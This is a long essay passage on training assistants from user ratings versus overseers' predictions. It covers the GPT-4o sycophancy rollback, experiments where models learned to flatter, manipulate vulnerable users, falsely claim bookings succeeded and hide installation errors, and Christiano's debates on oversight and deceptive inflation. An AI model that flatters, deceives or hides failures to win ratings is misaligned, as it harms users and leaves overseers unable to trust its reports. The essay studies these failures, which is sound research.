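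The main justification for substituted judgement is that the patient cannot answer, but the woman planning a trip to Rome can say how far her mother is able to walk. A developer who predicts her preference instead of asking saves her time or collects training data more cheaply. Those benefits may justify guessing when she can easily correct a mistake, such as an answer that is too long. They are a much weaker reason to guess when an assistant is about to buy non-refundable tickets.

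The autonomy objection also changes when the assistant can ask the user. If it proposes a plan and she accepts, the prediction has only helped her decide. Ballantyne and Style, two critics of the personalised predictor, suggest a medical equivalent: a model drafts an advance directive, and the person edits or approves it while she still can. The objection still applies when the system acts on its prediction without telling the user.

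Being able to approve or reject plans protects a user less when training has already narrowed the options. If overseers thought people like her shouldn't want a certain plan, the assistant may never show it to her, so she can't choose it. To find missing options, developers could ask some users what they want before showing them any answer, then check whether the assistant offers it.

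## When the user's own rating misleads

In the earlier cases, the user's own judgement is the check on the overseer's. That check works badly if she judges an answer before she knows how following it will turn out. A traveller who clicks thumbs-up on plan A, for example, has not yet walked any of its 24 kilometres. Such clicks are easy to collect. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that it had trained partly on them, and began withdrawing it three days later.

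### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, which measure whether answers are correct, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. An update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

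Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small group and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. None of the tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

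After two days of monitoring, including user feedback, OpenAI could see by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI is sure about these events but less sure about their cause. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". The second, published on 2 May, is more cautious. It says that the update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and that each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that this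 happened broadly. Neither account mentions retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have been the most direct test of that signal's role.

The evidence is therefore stronger against using clicks as a test than against training on them. Whatever made the model sycophantic, the users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it for that reason. This fits how Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy, as a model exploiting evaluators' quirks to look preferable without giving better answers.

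OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and giving more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour or personality even if A/B tests looked good, which in effect lets its staff overrule users' clicks. Other changes gave users more say. The company planned an early trial in which volunteers could comment on some new versions, and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

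### Training on users who can be manipulated

Experiments can isolate the effect of user feedback in a way that the GPT-4o episode cannot. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the assistant on the conversations with the best and worst ratings, collected new conversations with the updated assistant, and repeated the process. They tried four kinds of conversation:

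| The user wants | What earned good ratings | What the assistant learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| To talk about a problem, such as a temptation to use drugs | Support for the harmful urge | Encourage it |
| To book a flight or other ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on trying something harmful, such as smoking | A user who tried it and enjoyed it at first | Leave out the drawbacks |
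| An answer to a political question | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In real life, many people with a drug problem would rate honest advice more highly than encouragement. The researchers therefore ran the first kind of conversation again with a mixture of users. Only users whose backgrounds suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot rewarded harmful replies. Even when these users made up 2 per cent of the total, the assistant learned to recognise them from context and encourage their harmful urges, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when it was not told that a user was gullible.

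Averages hide this kind of failure. Suppose that manipulation raises the share of good ratings from 30 to 90 per cent among the vulnerable 2 per cent of users and changes nothing for the others. The overall share then rises by 1.2 percentage points, which an A/B test would record as a small improvement. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13 per cent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard benchmarks also missed the problem in the experiment, where an assistant trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored no differently from the original model on sycophancy and toxicity.

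Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using a judge model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better but was unreliable. In the booking task, it stopped the assistant from lying about failed bookings, but the assistant then learned to steer people away from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This behaviour was harder for the judge model to recognise as harmful.

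The users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues designed them so that harmful replies would earn good ratings. They call their set-up for advice on harmful choices unrealistic. The results are good evidence of how training on such ratings affects a model, but they don't show how many real users would give them.

The researchers also explain why paid raters are harder to manipulate than users. An assistant usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general, whereas a user reveals a lot about herself in the conversation she is about to rate. But Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and others in which training on human feedback made models better at misleading raters about factual and coding questions.

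### Live feedback from users

Developers still train on users' reactions, and which reaction they choose matters. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers working on Meta's AI assistant compared how well thumbs-up, thumbs-down and "Love" reactions predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week. A 10-point increase in a user's share of thumbs-up went with 5 per cent higher odds of staying, and the link was stronger for Love reactions. Partly for this reason, the researchers chose Love as their main training signal.

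Love reactions also tended to go to encouraging and positive answers, which is a concern after GPT-4o's sycophancy. Return visits are at least a later signal than clicks, but they are not a judgement of whether the answers helped. A user who comes back every evening for reassurance counts as a success by this measure, even if she would rather have stopped.

The same problem affects the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommendation system. It argues that real reactions directly reflect what users prefer, so training on them reduces the risk of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. In live trials, training on reactions raised watch time by 0.61 per cent, compared with 0.54 per cent for training on a reward model. But longer watch time is not evidence that viewers were glad they watched.

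Users' messages in a conversation are more informative than a click. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched about 149,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT for replies such as "thank you" or "revise it". GPT-4 classified the replies using nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction. Its agreement with human experts, measured by kappa, was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, about as high as the experts' agreement with one another. Roughly one conversation in eight contained one of these signs.

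The researchers then turned complaints into training comparisons. An answer that a user complained about was labelled as the rejected one. GPT-4 summarised what the user seemed to want, such as short and direct answers, and wrote a new answer to be the preferred one. This produced 20,281 examples. In another version of the data, the model being trained wrote both answers, using the summary only for the preferred one.

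In the first version, the user's complaint about the losing answer is close to a first-party label. But she never saw the winning answer, so her preference for it is a prediction. GPT-4 might have understood her complaint and still written an answer she would have liked no better.

Training on this data improved three small models on standard tests. The researchers' own test compared Llama 3 trained on the GPT-4 version with the same model trained on UltraFeedback, a popular set of prompts with preferences chosen by GPT-4. The first model won 45.5 per cent of comparisons and lost 38.8 per cent. It won 50.8 per cent when the judge received the summary of what the user had wanted. But the judge was again GPT-4, which agreed with human experts on only 57 per cent of such comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 63 per cent. The original users did not judge the trained models.

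Complaints probably protect against some faults better than others. A user can see that an answer is longer than she asked for, but she has no reason yet to complain about flattery she enjoyed or a flight she wrongly believes is booked. Shi and colleagues also warn that dissatisfied users are more likely to comment. They found signs of dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and of satisfaction in 5,447, so the data may represent a critical minority. In a small example of an overseer overruling users, the researchers added an instruction that the new answers should be safe, because some users had asked for harmful material.

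### Rating an answer after seeing the outcome

Another approach is to delay the rating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that people who rate advice immediately are predicting how it will turn out, and that the assistant can influence that prediction. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate the advice.

They define two quantities. Let U be the total benefit that the user gets from what happens after the conversation, with later benefits counting for less. Then

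foresight value = average U, given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = average U, given what a world model predicts

A *world model* is a model that predicts what will happen next. The assistant's answer may change what the user decides to do, but it must not change the world model's prediction of what will follow from that decision. One way to ensure this is to leave the conversation out of the world model's input.

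Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. Buying an 8K set is worth 1 to him, buying any other set is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The shop's records do not give the resolution of the cheapest set, and there is a 20 per cent chance that it is 8K. The hindsight value of buying it is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1), or −0.6. If the assistant assures him that the set is 8K and he believes it, the foresight value is 1. He rates the assistant highly and buys the set, which he will probably regret.

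Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customer and the world model. The customer talked to assistants from two shops and made decisions. In ordinary training, the customer then said which service was better, while in the new method the customer first learned whether the chosen product had the required feature. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of advice.

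In the shopping task, true utility was −1 for a product that lacked the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable product scored the lowest price at which the customer could have got the feature, divided by the price paid. The results for a small model, Llama-2-7B, trained by reinforcement learning were:

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
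| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the small model itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback taught the assistant to claim that products had features they lacked. Its ratings were nearly perfect, but customers did worse than if they had left without buying anything, which scores 0.

The researchers then tested two versions of another small model with 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked an assistant about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product:

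| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who relied on them would have had no reason to choose the better assistant. The differences in the other three rows are large and very unlikely to be due to chance.

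Users' first ratings correlated with true utility for the assistant trained on simulated outcomes, but not significantly for the one trained on immediate feedback. Ratings seem to be more informative when the assistant has not learned to elicit high ones.

The researchers told participants what to shop for, and participants spent no money of their own, so their second ratings only approximate how a real buyer would feel. Still, the result is more relevant to users than the simulations, because real people believed the false claims and changed their ratings when they learned the truth.

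### If the simulation is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect world model does limited harm because the assistant cannot influence the world model's mistakes and so has no incentive to distort them. Their test supports this. When the small model served as its own simulator, utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the result for immediate feedback.

But an assistant can benefit from a mistake without having caused it. Suppose the world model, acting as the overseer, predicts that 90 per cent of one brand's televisions will meet the shopper's requirement, when the true share is 50 per cent. It values buying that brand at 0.8, when the true value is 0. It correctly predicts 80 per cent for another brand, which is worth 0.6. Training would push the assistant towards recommending the first brand, and shoppers who took that advice would be worse off by 0.6 on average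 than if they had bought the second. Running more simulations would not correct the error, because they would all share it. Optimising harder could make things worse, as with any flawed reward model.

The experiments were also an easy test for a simulator, since the outcome depended mostly on whether a product had a listed feature. Simulating whether a tired mother will enjoy her second afternoon in Rome is much harder. When the researchers compared their simulated customer with real people, it chose the same shop as the majority in all ten scenarios. Ten scenarios are too few to establish high accuracy, because a simulator that matched the majority only 80 per cent of the time would get all ten right about 11 per cent of the time.

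A correct simulation can also stop too soon. If each step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before, outcomes more than N steps ahead can account for at most γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between two answers. With γ at 0.9, that limit is 31 per cent after 10 steps and 0.5 per cent after 50. A simulation of a three-day holiday can cover nearly everything that matters, but a simulation of the results of career advice would have to run for years. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for long chains of events.

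A rating given after the outcome can also mislead, because the user may not know what he missed. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models have them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained on simulated outcomes mentions only the $950 one. The customer buys it, finds that the racks adjust, and has no reason to complain because he never learns about the cheaper one. Showing the evaluator all the products would remove the incentive to leave out the cheaper model, but real customers rarely have that information.

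### Plans that people prefer and plans that help

The shopping assistants earned good ratings by making false claims. People can also prefer the less useful of two honest answers. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 126 people answer 300 multi-step maths and trivia questions. Language models had written two step-by-step plans for each question. Participants said which plan they thought would help them answer more accurately or quickly, then followed one that the researchers had picked at random. They had a calculator or web search and three minutes per question.

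The researchers recorded 4,388 attempts and judged each plan by whether people got the answer right on the first try and how long they took, after adjusting for each person's skill. People preferred the more helpful plan less than 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In 129 cases, most people preferred the less helpful plan.

Differences in taste do not explain this result, since people did about equally well with plans they had preferred and plans they had rejected. They tended to prefer short plans and plans that repeated words from the question, but neither feature predicted success. Balepur and colleagues examined the 129 cases and concluded that people had missed flaws, liked steps that only looked good, or avoided unfamiliar methods. They also found that people often failed because they carried out a valid step badly, which is hard to predict from reading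 a plan.

The 63 per cent figure probably understates people's judgement somewhat, because the researchers measured helpfulness from only about seven attempts per plan, which makes the measure noisy. If one plan led to a correct first answer 75 per cent of the time and another 65 per cent, the better plan would have the higher accuracy in only about two thirds of samples that size, counting ties as half. The researchers also used speed, which adds information, but some of the plans labelled "less helpful" may still have been the better ones.

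Overseers did no better than users. Six reward models, GPT-4o, and a GPT-4o agent that tried to follow the plans itself all predicted the more helpful plan less than 63 per cent of the time. The reward models gave higher scores to the plans people preferred than to those that helped. The study is good evidence that a user's first impression can be wrong, but the useful information came from watching people try the plans, and the study gives no reason to replace the user's impression with a judge model's.

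### Emotional support

Help is harder to define when someone is upset. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied whether people notice when a sympathetic reply also endorses the writer's view of events. If someone writes that her sister ignored her out of spite, a reply might comfort her and either suggest other explanations or agree that it was spite.

The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reply to 2,991 Reddit posts in three ways: with no special instruction, as a close friend and as a therapist. Two judge models scored the replies for soothing, reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing the writer's interpretation. Both roles made the replies more soothing. As a friend, the model endorsed more and reframed less than it did without a role. As a therapist, it did the reverse.

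Then 94 American adults rated replies to 30 of the posts without knowing which role had produced each one. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the friend's replies 2.87 for helpfulness on average, the therapist's 2.78 and those from the version with no role 2.73. They also often missed endorsement when asked to look for it. Of the 30 instances that two clinically trained judges had both identified, the majority of lay raters found 18, or 60 per cent. With so few instances, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 75 per cent.

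The trained judges are a weak standard for endorsement, because their agreement with each other had a kappa of only 0.40, against 0.80 for soothing. The average lay score had a kappa of 0.41 with the average trained score. Averaging tends to raise agreement, so this does not show that the lay raters are as good as the trained ones, but the gap may be smaller than it appears from the 60 per cent figure. The judge models agreed with the trained average more closely than the lay raters did, with kappas of 0.63 and 0.65.

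Chi and colleagues did not measure whether endorsement does harm, and they accept that it is sometimes right, for instance when someone has been treated unfairly. The lay raters were also strangers to the people who wrote the posts, so their ratings are third-party labels. The study shows that overall ratings can fail to reflect a difference in behaviour that may matter, but not that the writers would have liked a reply that was bad for them. Testing that would require asking the writers at the time and again some weeks later.

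### When an overseer may serve the user better

There is a reasonable case for sometimes trusting an overseer over the user's own rating. People ask for advice at least partly for its results. An immediate rating can only reflect the results the user expects, and the assistant she is rating has supplied much of the evidence for that expectation. An overseer may see that the booking failed, know about the cheaper dishwasher, or wait for the outcome. An overseer is also harder for the assistant to target. If the aim is to give the woman planning her trip the itinerary she will be glad she chose, a good prediction of her later view could be a better reward signal than her first reaction.

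This argument works only if the overseer has such an advantage, as someone who checks the booking log clearly does. The judge models in the planning study had no such advantage, and the trained judges of emotional support had relevant knowledge but often disagreed.

The obvious objection is that this argument licenses paternalism. An overseer who disapproves of a user's choice can always claim that she will regret it, and can treat her objections as more evidence that she is short-sighted. The people who removed impatient options from strangers' choices showed that a sincere belief that one is helping is no safeguard. An appeal to the user's welfare is no safeguard either. In the reasoning that Williams and colleagues had their manipulative assistants write out, harmful replies were almost always justified as good for the user.

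But a developer can test the prediction that "she will regret it". The developer can record the woman's first choice between the two plans and an overseer's prediction of which she will favour after the trip, then ask her when she gets home. When the choice and the prediction differ, exactly one matches her later answer, so the overseer is more accurate than her first choice only if the overseer is right in more than half of the disagreements. If the overseer is right in 60 per cent of them, about 100 disagreements would put the result two standard errors above an even split. An overseer who fails this test cannot justify overruling her on grounds of accuracy.

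She will have taken only one of the trips, so her view of the other is still partly a guess. The developer can avoid this problem by training one assistant on clicks and another on overseers' predictions, assigning users to them at random, and comparing how satisfied the two groups are later. The human study by Liang and colleagues used a similar design, with simulated outcomes in place of overseers' predictions. The follow-up should include people who ignored the advice and tell users about any good options the assistant left out. Someone other than the assistant should ask the questions, because an assistant that can influence a user's first rating may also be able to influence her later one.

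Even an overseer who passes has shown only that such predictions are accurate on average. The autonomy objection still applies if the woman asks for plan A, understands how much walking it involves and wants it anyway. The assistant can mention that her mother may get tired, but it should then give the woman plan A.

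## Christiano's case that rough predictions can be safe enough

Strangers and language models are often wrong more than a quarter of the time when they predict an individual's preferences. Paul Christiano argues that an AI system could avoid disaster with much rougher predictions, as long as it predicts the right kind of preference. Nobody has checked this claim against users' own labels, so his argument is the only support for it.

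### Act-based agents

In a post on Arbital, a website for explanations of AI alignment and other subjects, Christiano groups three kinds of learning system under the name *act-based agents*:

- An *approval-directed agent* takes the action that the user would most approve of.
- An *imitation learner* takes the action that the user would tell it to take.
- A *narrow value learner* takes the action that the user would prefer it to take.

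An imitation learner and an approval-directed agent can act differently. If the woman planning three days in Rome would have picked the first hotel on a list, the imitation learner books that one. The approval-directed agent might book a quieter hotel she had overlooked, if it predicts she would be pleased.

All three aim at the user's short-term, instrumental preferences, meaning what she wants done next as a means to something else. Christiano illustrates the possible targets with a machine choosing a chess move. Its owner may have preferences about the move itself, about keeping a bishop, about winning the game, about the respect that winning would bring his research team, and about living a fulfilling life. An act-based agent aims at preferences near the start of that list, so it does not need a full account of what its owner values. Christiano says he is unsure what exactly makes a preference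 "narrow", or at what scale errors stop being harmless.

An assistant trained on ratings of single answers resembles an approval-directed agent, except that the approval usually comes from an overseer instead of the user.

A later comment, *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection*, specifies that the relevant preferences are those a person would have about the near term after thinking for a long time. It compares an immediate preference to the move that the neural network of AlphaZero, a chess program, ranks highest before searching, and a preference on reflection to the move the program chooses after a long search. Preferences on reflection are a better target but harder to check, because a developer can record the woman's first reaction to a plan but not what she would have thought after considering it for a month.

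### The robustness argument

Christiano's argument has roughly five steps:

1. An act-based agent chooses each action by predicting what the user would approve of, ask for or prefer.
2. Even a crude model of a person predicts that she would object to being killed or deceived, and that she would want the agent to consult her.
3. An agent with a crude model will therefore avoid such harms and ask her what to do.
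4. A user who is alive, undeceived and consulted can correct the agent's other mistakes.
5. The agent's behaviour will therefore approach what she wants, even if its first predictions were poor.

Christiano pictures the right behaviour as surrounded by a massive crater of "good enough" behaviours. A system that starts anywhere in the crater ends up in the same place, so its designers only need to get it into the crater.

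A user's corrections can fix an error that all the overseers share, which averaging their predictions cannot. The user whose ideal level of detail is 0.2, but whose overseers all predict 0.4, can say that the answer is too long. If each complaint halves the gap, the level falls to 0.3, then 0.25, and reaches about 0.21 after five complaints. Starting from 0.8, it would take only two more complaints to get as close.

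But this works only for errors that the user notices and thinks worth mentioning. If she tolerates any gap of 0.1 or less, the level stays at 0.3. And if the assistant persuades her that she likes long answers, her corrections will lead it to the wrong level, so the argument holds only if the agent avoids manipulating her from the start.

### A gross harm and a close tradeoff

Suppose a user's approval of an action ranges from −100 to 100, and a crude model predicts it with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 20. She would give −100 to an action that killed her. The model would have about a one in 3.5 million chance of rating that action above zero.

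Now suppose the assistant could save her 20 minutes a week by giving a travel company access to her calendar and messages. She would give up that much privacy for 30 minutes a week but not for 20, so her approval is −5. About 40 per cent of the time, the same model will wrongly predict that she approves. Its errors are no larger than before, but her actual approval is now close to zero.

Christiano's argument therefore covers only the first case. A vague idea of what people are like is enough to know that they don't want to die, but it is little help in predicting how many minutes one person would want in exchange for her messages.

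The agent could ask her, which would work for a single large decision, but an assistant that handles someone's email may make dozens of small disclosures a day. How many interruptions to accept in exchange for control over them is another value tradeoff on which people differ. Some mistakes also can't be undone, because the travel company will already have read her messages by the time she objects.

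Christiano's claim is about avoiding very bad outcomes, so none of this refutes it. A developer could accept the claim and still need first-party labels to find out whether the assistant handles privacy as its users would.

### Will a predictor of people generalise correctly?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early researcher on AI alignment, doubts that rough predictions would reliably rule out even gross harms. As Christiano describes the objection in the comments on his post, a system that predicts people might learn the general rule that they take and approve actions that maximise expected utility. The system would have to work out what counts as utility, and might get it slightly wrong. It could then predict that the user would approve of an action that kills her, because that action scores highest by the values it attributes to her.

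Such a system could look accurate for a long time. One predictor might have learned that the woman approves of bookings that suit her, and another that she approves of whatever makes her report the most satisfaction. Their predictions would match for hotels and restaurants but differ on whether she would approve of being drugged, which her booking history never covers.

Christiano is unconvinced by the objection. He says it would be a comically bad prediction that a person would endorse her own death, so the disagreement is about how hard it would be for a system to detect that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. He allows that the flaw may look so obvious to us only because we are humans predicting humans. His reply seems strong if the system is a language model, since its training text includes a great deal about how people feel about being killed or drugged. But a system can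 contain that knowledge without using it to choose its actions, particularly if training rewards something else.

The researcher Jessica Taylor raised a related worry, though she was not fully convinced by it. Predicting what someone will do over two weeks of research takes more than recognising patterns, because the person makes plans. An efficient predictor might infer the person's goal and then do its own planning to reach it. If it plans well but infers goals only moderately well, most of its predictions will be right, and a few will be competent plans for the wrong goal. On this view, a very accurate predictor is safe but a partly accurate one may not be, which is nearly the opposite of the crater.

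Christiano answers that training will replace such a predictor with a similar one that infers goals better, once there are examples on which the two differ. He also argues that an agent that defers to people can safely start with mistaken ideas about how to make decisions, because people can correct those ideas later. Both answers assume that the first serious mistake is survivable.

Ryan Carey raises a different problem in the same comments. He accepts that actions near the good ones may be good if the agent samples from the kinds of actions people take. But an agent that searches for the highest-scoring action may find a strange one that scores well by mistake. In the numerical example, a search through ten million fatal actions would find about three that the model wrongly rated above zero. These would still rank below any action rated 50, but heavy-tailed errors could rank one of them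 first.

Carey mentions *quantilizing* as an alternative to searching for the highest-rated action. The agent picks at random from, say, the best-rated 1 per cent of the actions a person might take. If one in a million of the full set of actions is catastrophic, the agent has at most a one in 10,000 chance of picking one, however inaccurate the model's ratings are. But the agent usually misses the best action.

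Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about what to do next. In another exchange on Arbital, Christiano considers a user who tells an AI to paint all the cars pink. An act-based agent treats the instruction as evidence about which individual steps she would approve, and it should learn that she would reject steps with huge side effects. Christiano would leave most such problems to learning, partly because hand-written solutions have a poor record in AI. He thinks it is an empirical question which of these problems will be hard to solve by learning.

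Yudkowsky replies that the evidence may not arrive in time. Christiano can say that better predictors would avoid any bad behavior seen in simple systems, while Yudkowsky can ascribe good behavior to test problems that were too much like the training problems. His point is hard to answer with accuracy figures, since a million correct predictions about ordinary requests don't show how a predictor would treat an action unlike any in those requests. Yudkowsky isn't against trying both approaches in parallel.

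### An overseer who understands the action

According to Christiano, all act-based agents share the drawback of having only as much foresight as their users. If a user can't tell that a plan will end badly, a system that predicts her approval will carry it out.

He therefore thinks that users need to be roughly the intellectual peers of their AI systems. He thinks this is less demanding than it sounds, because a user can spend days evaluating a decision that the system made in seconds, get help from other AI systems, or delegate the evaluation to people she trusts, such as a company's engineers. But delegation brings back the problem of third-party labels, because an engineer who understands a plan may still misjudge whether the user would want it.

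Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the condition more formally. An overseer cares about U(y), the value of an action y, and gives the agent a reward B(y). If B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to the agent, then the agent's best way to get a high reward is to do what is really best. Roughly, "efficient" means that the agent cannot foresee the overseer's mistakes:

average of B(y) = average of U(y), given everything the agent knows

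An overseer can meet this condition while making many errors. But it is hard to meet, even for an overseer smarter than the agent, because the agent has more information about how it arrived at the action.

Christiano's example is an agent asked to draw an original picture. The agent needs only one existing picture to copy with a few changes, but to rule out copying, the overseer may have to compare the result with every picture in existence. Suppose the overseer gives a skilful copy 10 if it looks original and 2, its true value, if she recognises it. The agent's own original pictures are worth 7. If she recognises 30 per cent of copies, a copy scores 7.6 on average and the agent will copy. She has to recognise more than 37.5 per cent for original pictures to score higher on average.

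One remedy is to show the overseer how the agent chose its action, including any picture it looked at. That is harder if the agent memorised the picture during training. Developers could also train the agent to explain itself, but an honest explanation will sometimes lower the agent's reward.

Another remedy is to reject any action the overseer can't understand. Christiano has discussed an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and justifies it with physics nobody understands. Rejecting such proposals is safe, but it gives up every good action whose merits the overseer can't understand, and developers who accept such actions may pull ahead.

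Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI alignment, objects that watching the agent's reasoning may not be enough. Christiano hoped that a smart overseer with access to that reasoning could spot an attempt to exploit her, but training can lead the agent to exploit flaws in the evaluation without intending to. If a line of thought on some unrelated subject happens to produce answers that the overseer overrates, training will reinforce it, and an overseer looking for an intention to mislead will not find one.

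One reply was that training changes a model gradually, so an overseer could inspect a series of versions and go back to the last acceptable one. Dai answered that training could make up for its lack of intelligence with a huge number of attempts, and that ruling out one class of flaw leaves the others. The experiments on overoptimisation support his concern, because training exploited flaws that the trained model did not need to know about. An overseer's errors therefore need to be hard for the training process to find and hard for the agent to foresee.

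### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this mathematically for raters who cannot see everything a system did. Such limits are increasingly common, since an assistant may browse websites or run software in the background while the rater sees only its final report.

Let G be the true value of everything that happened. The rater sees part of it, forms a belief about the rest, and judges by the average value she expects given that belief, which the researchers call G_obs. They prove that if what happened always determines what she sees, standard training with unlimited comparisons pushes the system to maximise G_obs instead of G. The *overestimation error* is

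E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)

and the underestimation error, E⁻, is the same with the two terms swapped. A system shows *deceptive inflation* if, compared with the system that is truly best for the user, it has a higher average overestimation error and also looks better to the rater.

The researchers' main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. In a simplified version, a working program is worth 4 to the user and a skipped installation is worth 0. A failure is worth −1 if the user sees the error message, since she can fix the problem, and −4 if she doesn't. Half of all attempts succeed, and after a success the log looks the same whether or not the assistant is hiding errors.

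If the log is empty, the assistant either skipped the installation or hid a failure. The rater thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a hidden failure, so she values an empty log at 0.1 × (−4), or −0.4.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Rater's average estimate | Average overestimation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows errors | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Tries and hides errors | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
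| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |

Training on the rater's judgements teaches the assistant to hide errors, though users would be better off seeing them. Both conditions for deceptive inflation hold, since the overestimation error rises from 0 to 1.8 and the rater's estimate rises from 1.5 to 1.8. Training rewards hiding errors unless the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above 25 per cent.

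Too much suspicion is also a problem. Suppose another program always installs correctly but leaves the log empty unless the assistant prints a long report. The working program is worth 4, or 3 with the report, which the user finds annoying. A rater who thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean a skipped installation values it at 2, so the assistant will print the report. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, in which the assistant reduces the rater's underestimation error but leaves the user worse off. The child in Emmons's comparison who carried his broom past the television was doing the same.

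Neither definition refers to what the system intends, so Wei Dai's unintended flaws would count too. In the AXRP interview, Emmons explains that he and his co-authors deliberately avoided assumptions about the system's mental processes.

This is a serious problem for Christiano's argument when developers train on ratings. A crude model of a person predicts that she would object if she knew the assistant had hidden an error. But her rating records what she thinks without knowing about the error. A system that learns to predict her ratings therefore learns that hidden errors are acceptable, and it never receives the correction that was supposed to bring it back to the right behaviour. To get that correction, the system has to predict what she would say if she were fully informed. Asking her again after the outcome helps only if the failure has been discovered by then.

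Lang and colleagues also ask whether a developer could correct for what raters can't see. In simulations, they gave the training method an exact model of the raters' beliefs. It then found the best behaviour in three of four cases where standard training had failed, although they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant was hiding errors, so her choices reveal only her average opinion of the two cases, and she might like having errors hidden.

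The researchers prove that when the raters' choices leave no such ambiguity, a small mistake in modelling the raters' beliefs causes only a small mistake in the inferred values. This supports a limited version of Christiano's claim, in which a rough model of the overseer is good enough if the overseer can see the differences that matter.

The proofs assume a single rater with fixed values, whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula applied to her beliefs. The researchers consider this optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. The proofs also don't cover systems that describe their own work to the rater, such as an assistant that manages someone's savings and falsely reports a profit.

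### Overseeing more capable systems

These problems get harder as systems improve, because there is more that an overseer can't see or follow. In the experiment with medical questions, only a stronger judge revealed the decline, and there may be no stronger judge for the most capable systems.

Much recent work looks for other sources of information. A 2025 research agenda from Anthropic recommends checking whether a model reaches its outputs "for the right reason", as well as whether the outputs appear harmless. It suggests that studying a model's reasoning could improve oversight during training and help predict how the model will behave in unfamiliar situations. Christiano wanted overseers to have similar access, although Wei Dai's objection still applies to reasoning that looks innocent. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain and Bridgers, 2024) proposes combining human and AI oversight so that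 each makes up for what the other lacks.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* is less hopeful that people can keep up with AIs. It argues that as AI systems become more capable, it becomes uncompetitive, and eventually infeasible, to avoid deferring to them on more and more decisions. Full deference would mean letting AIs do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. Many of these tasks are open-ended and extremely hard to check.

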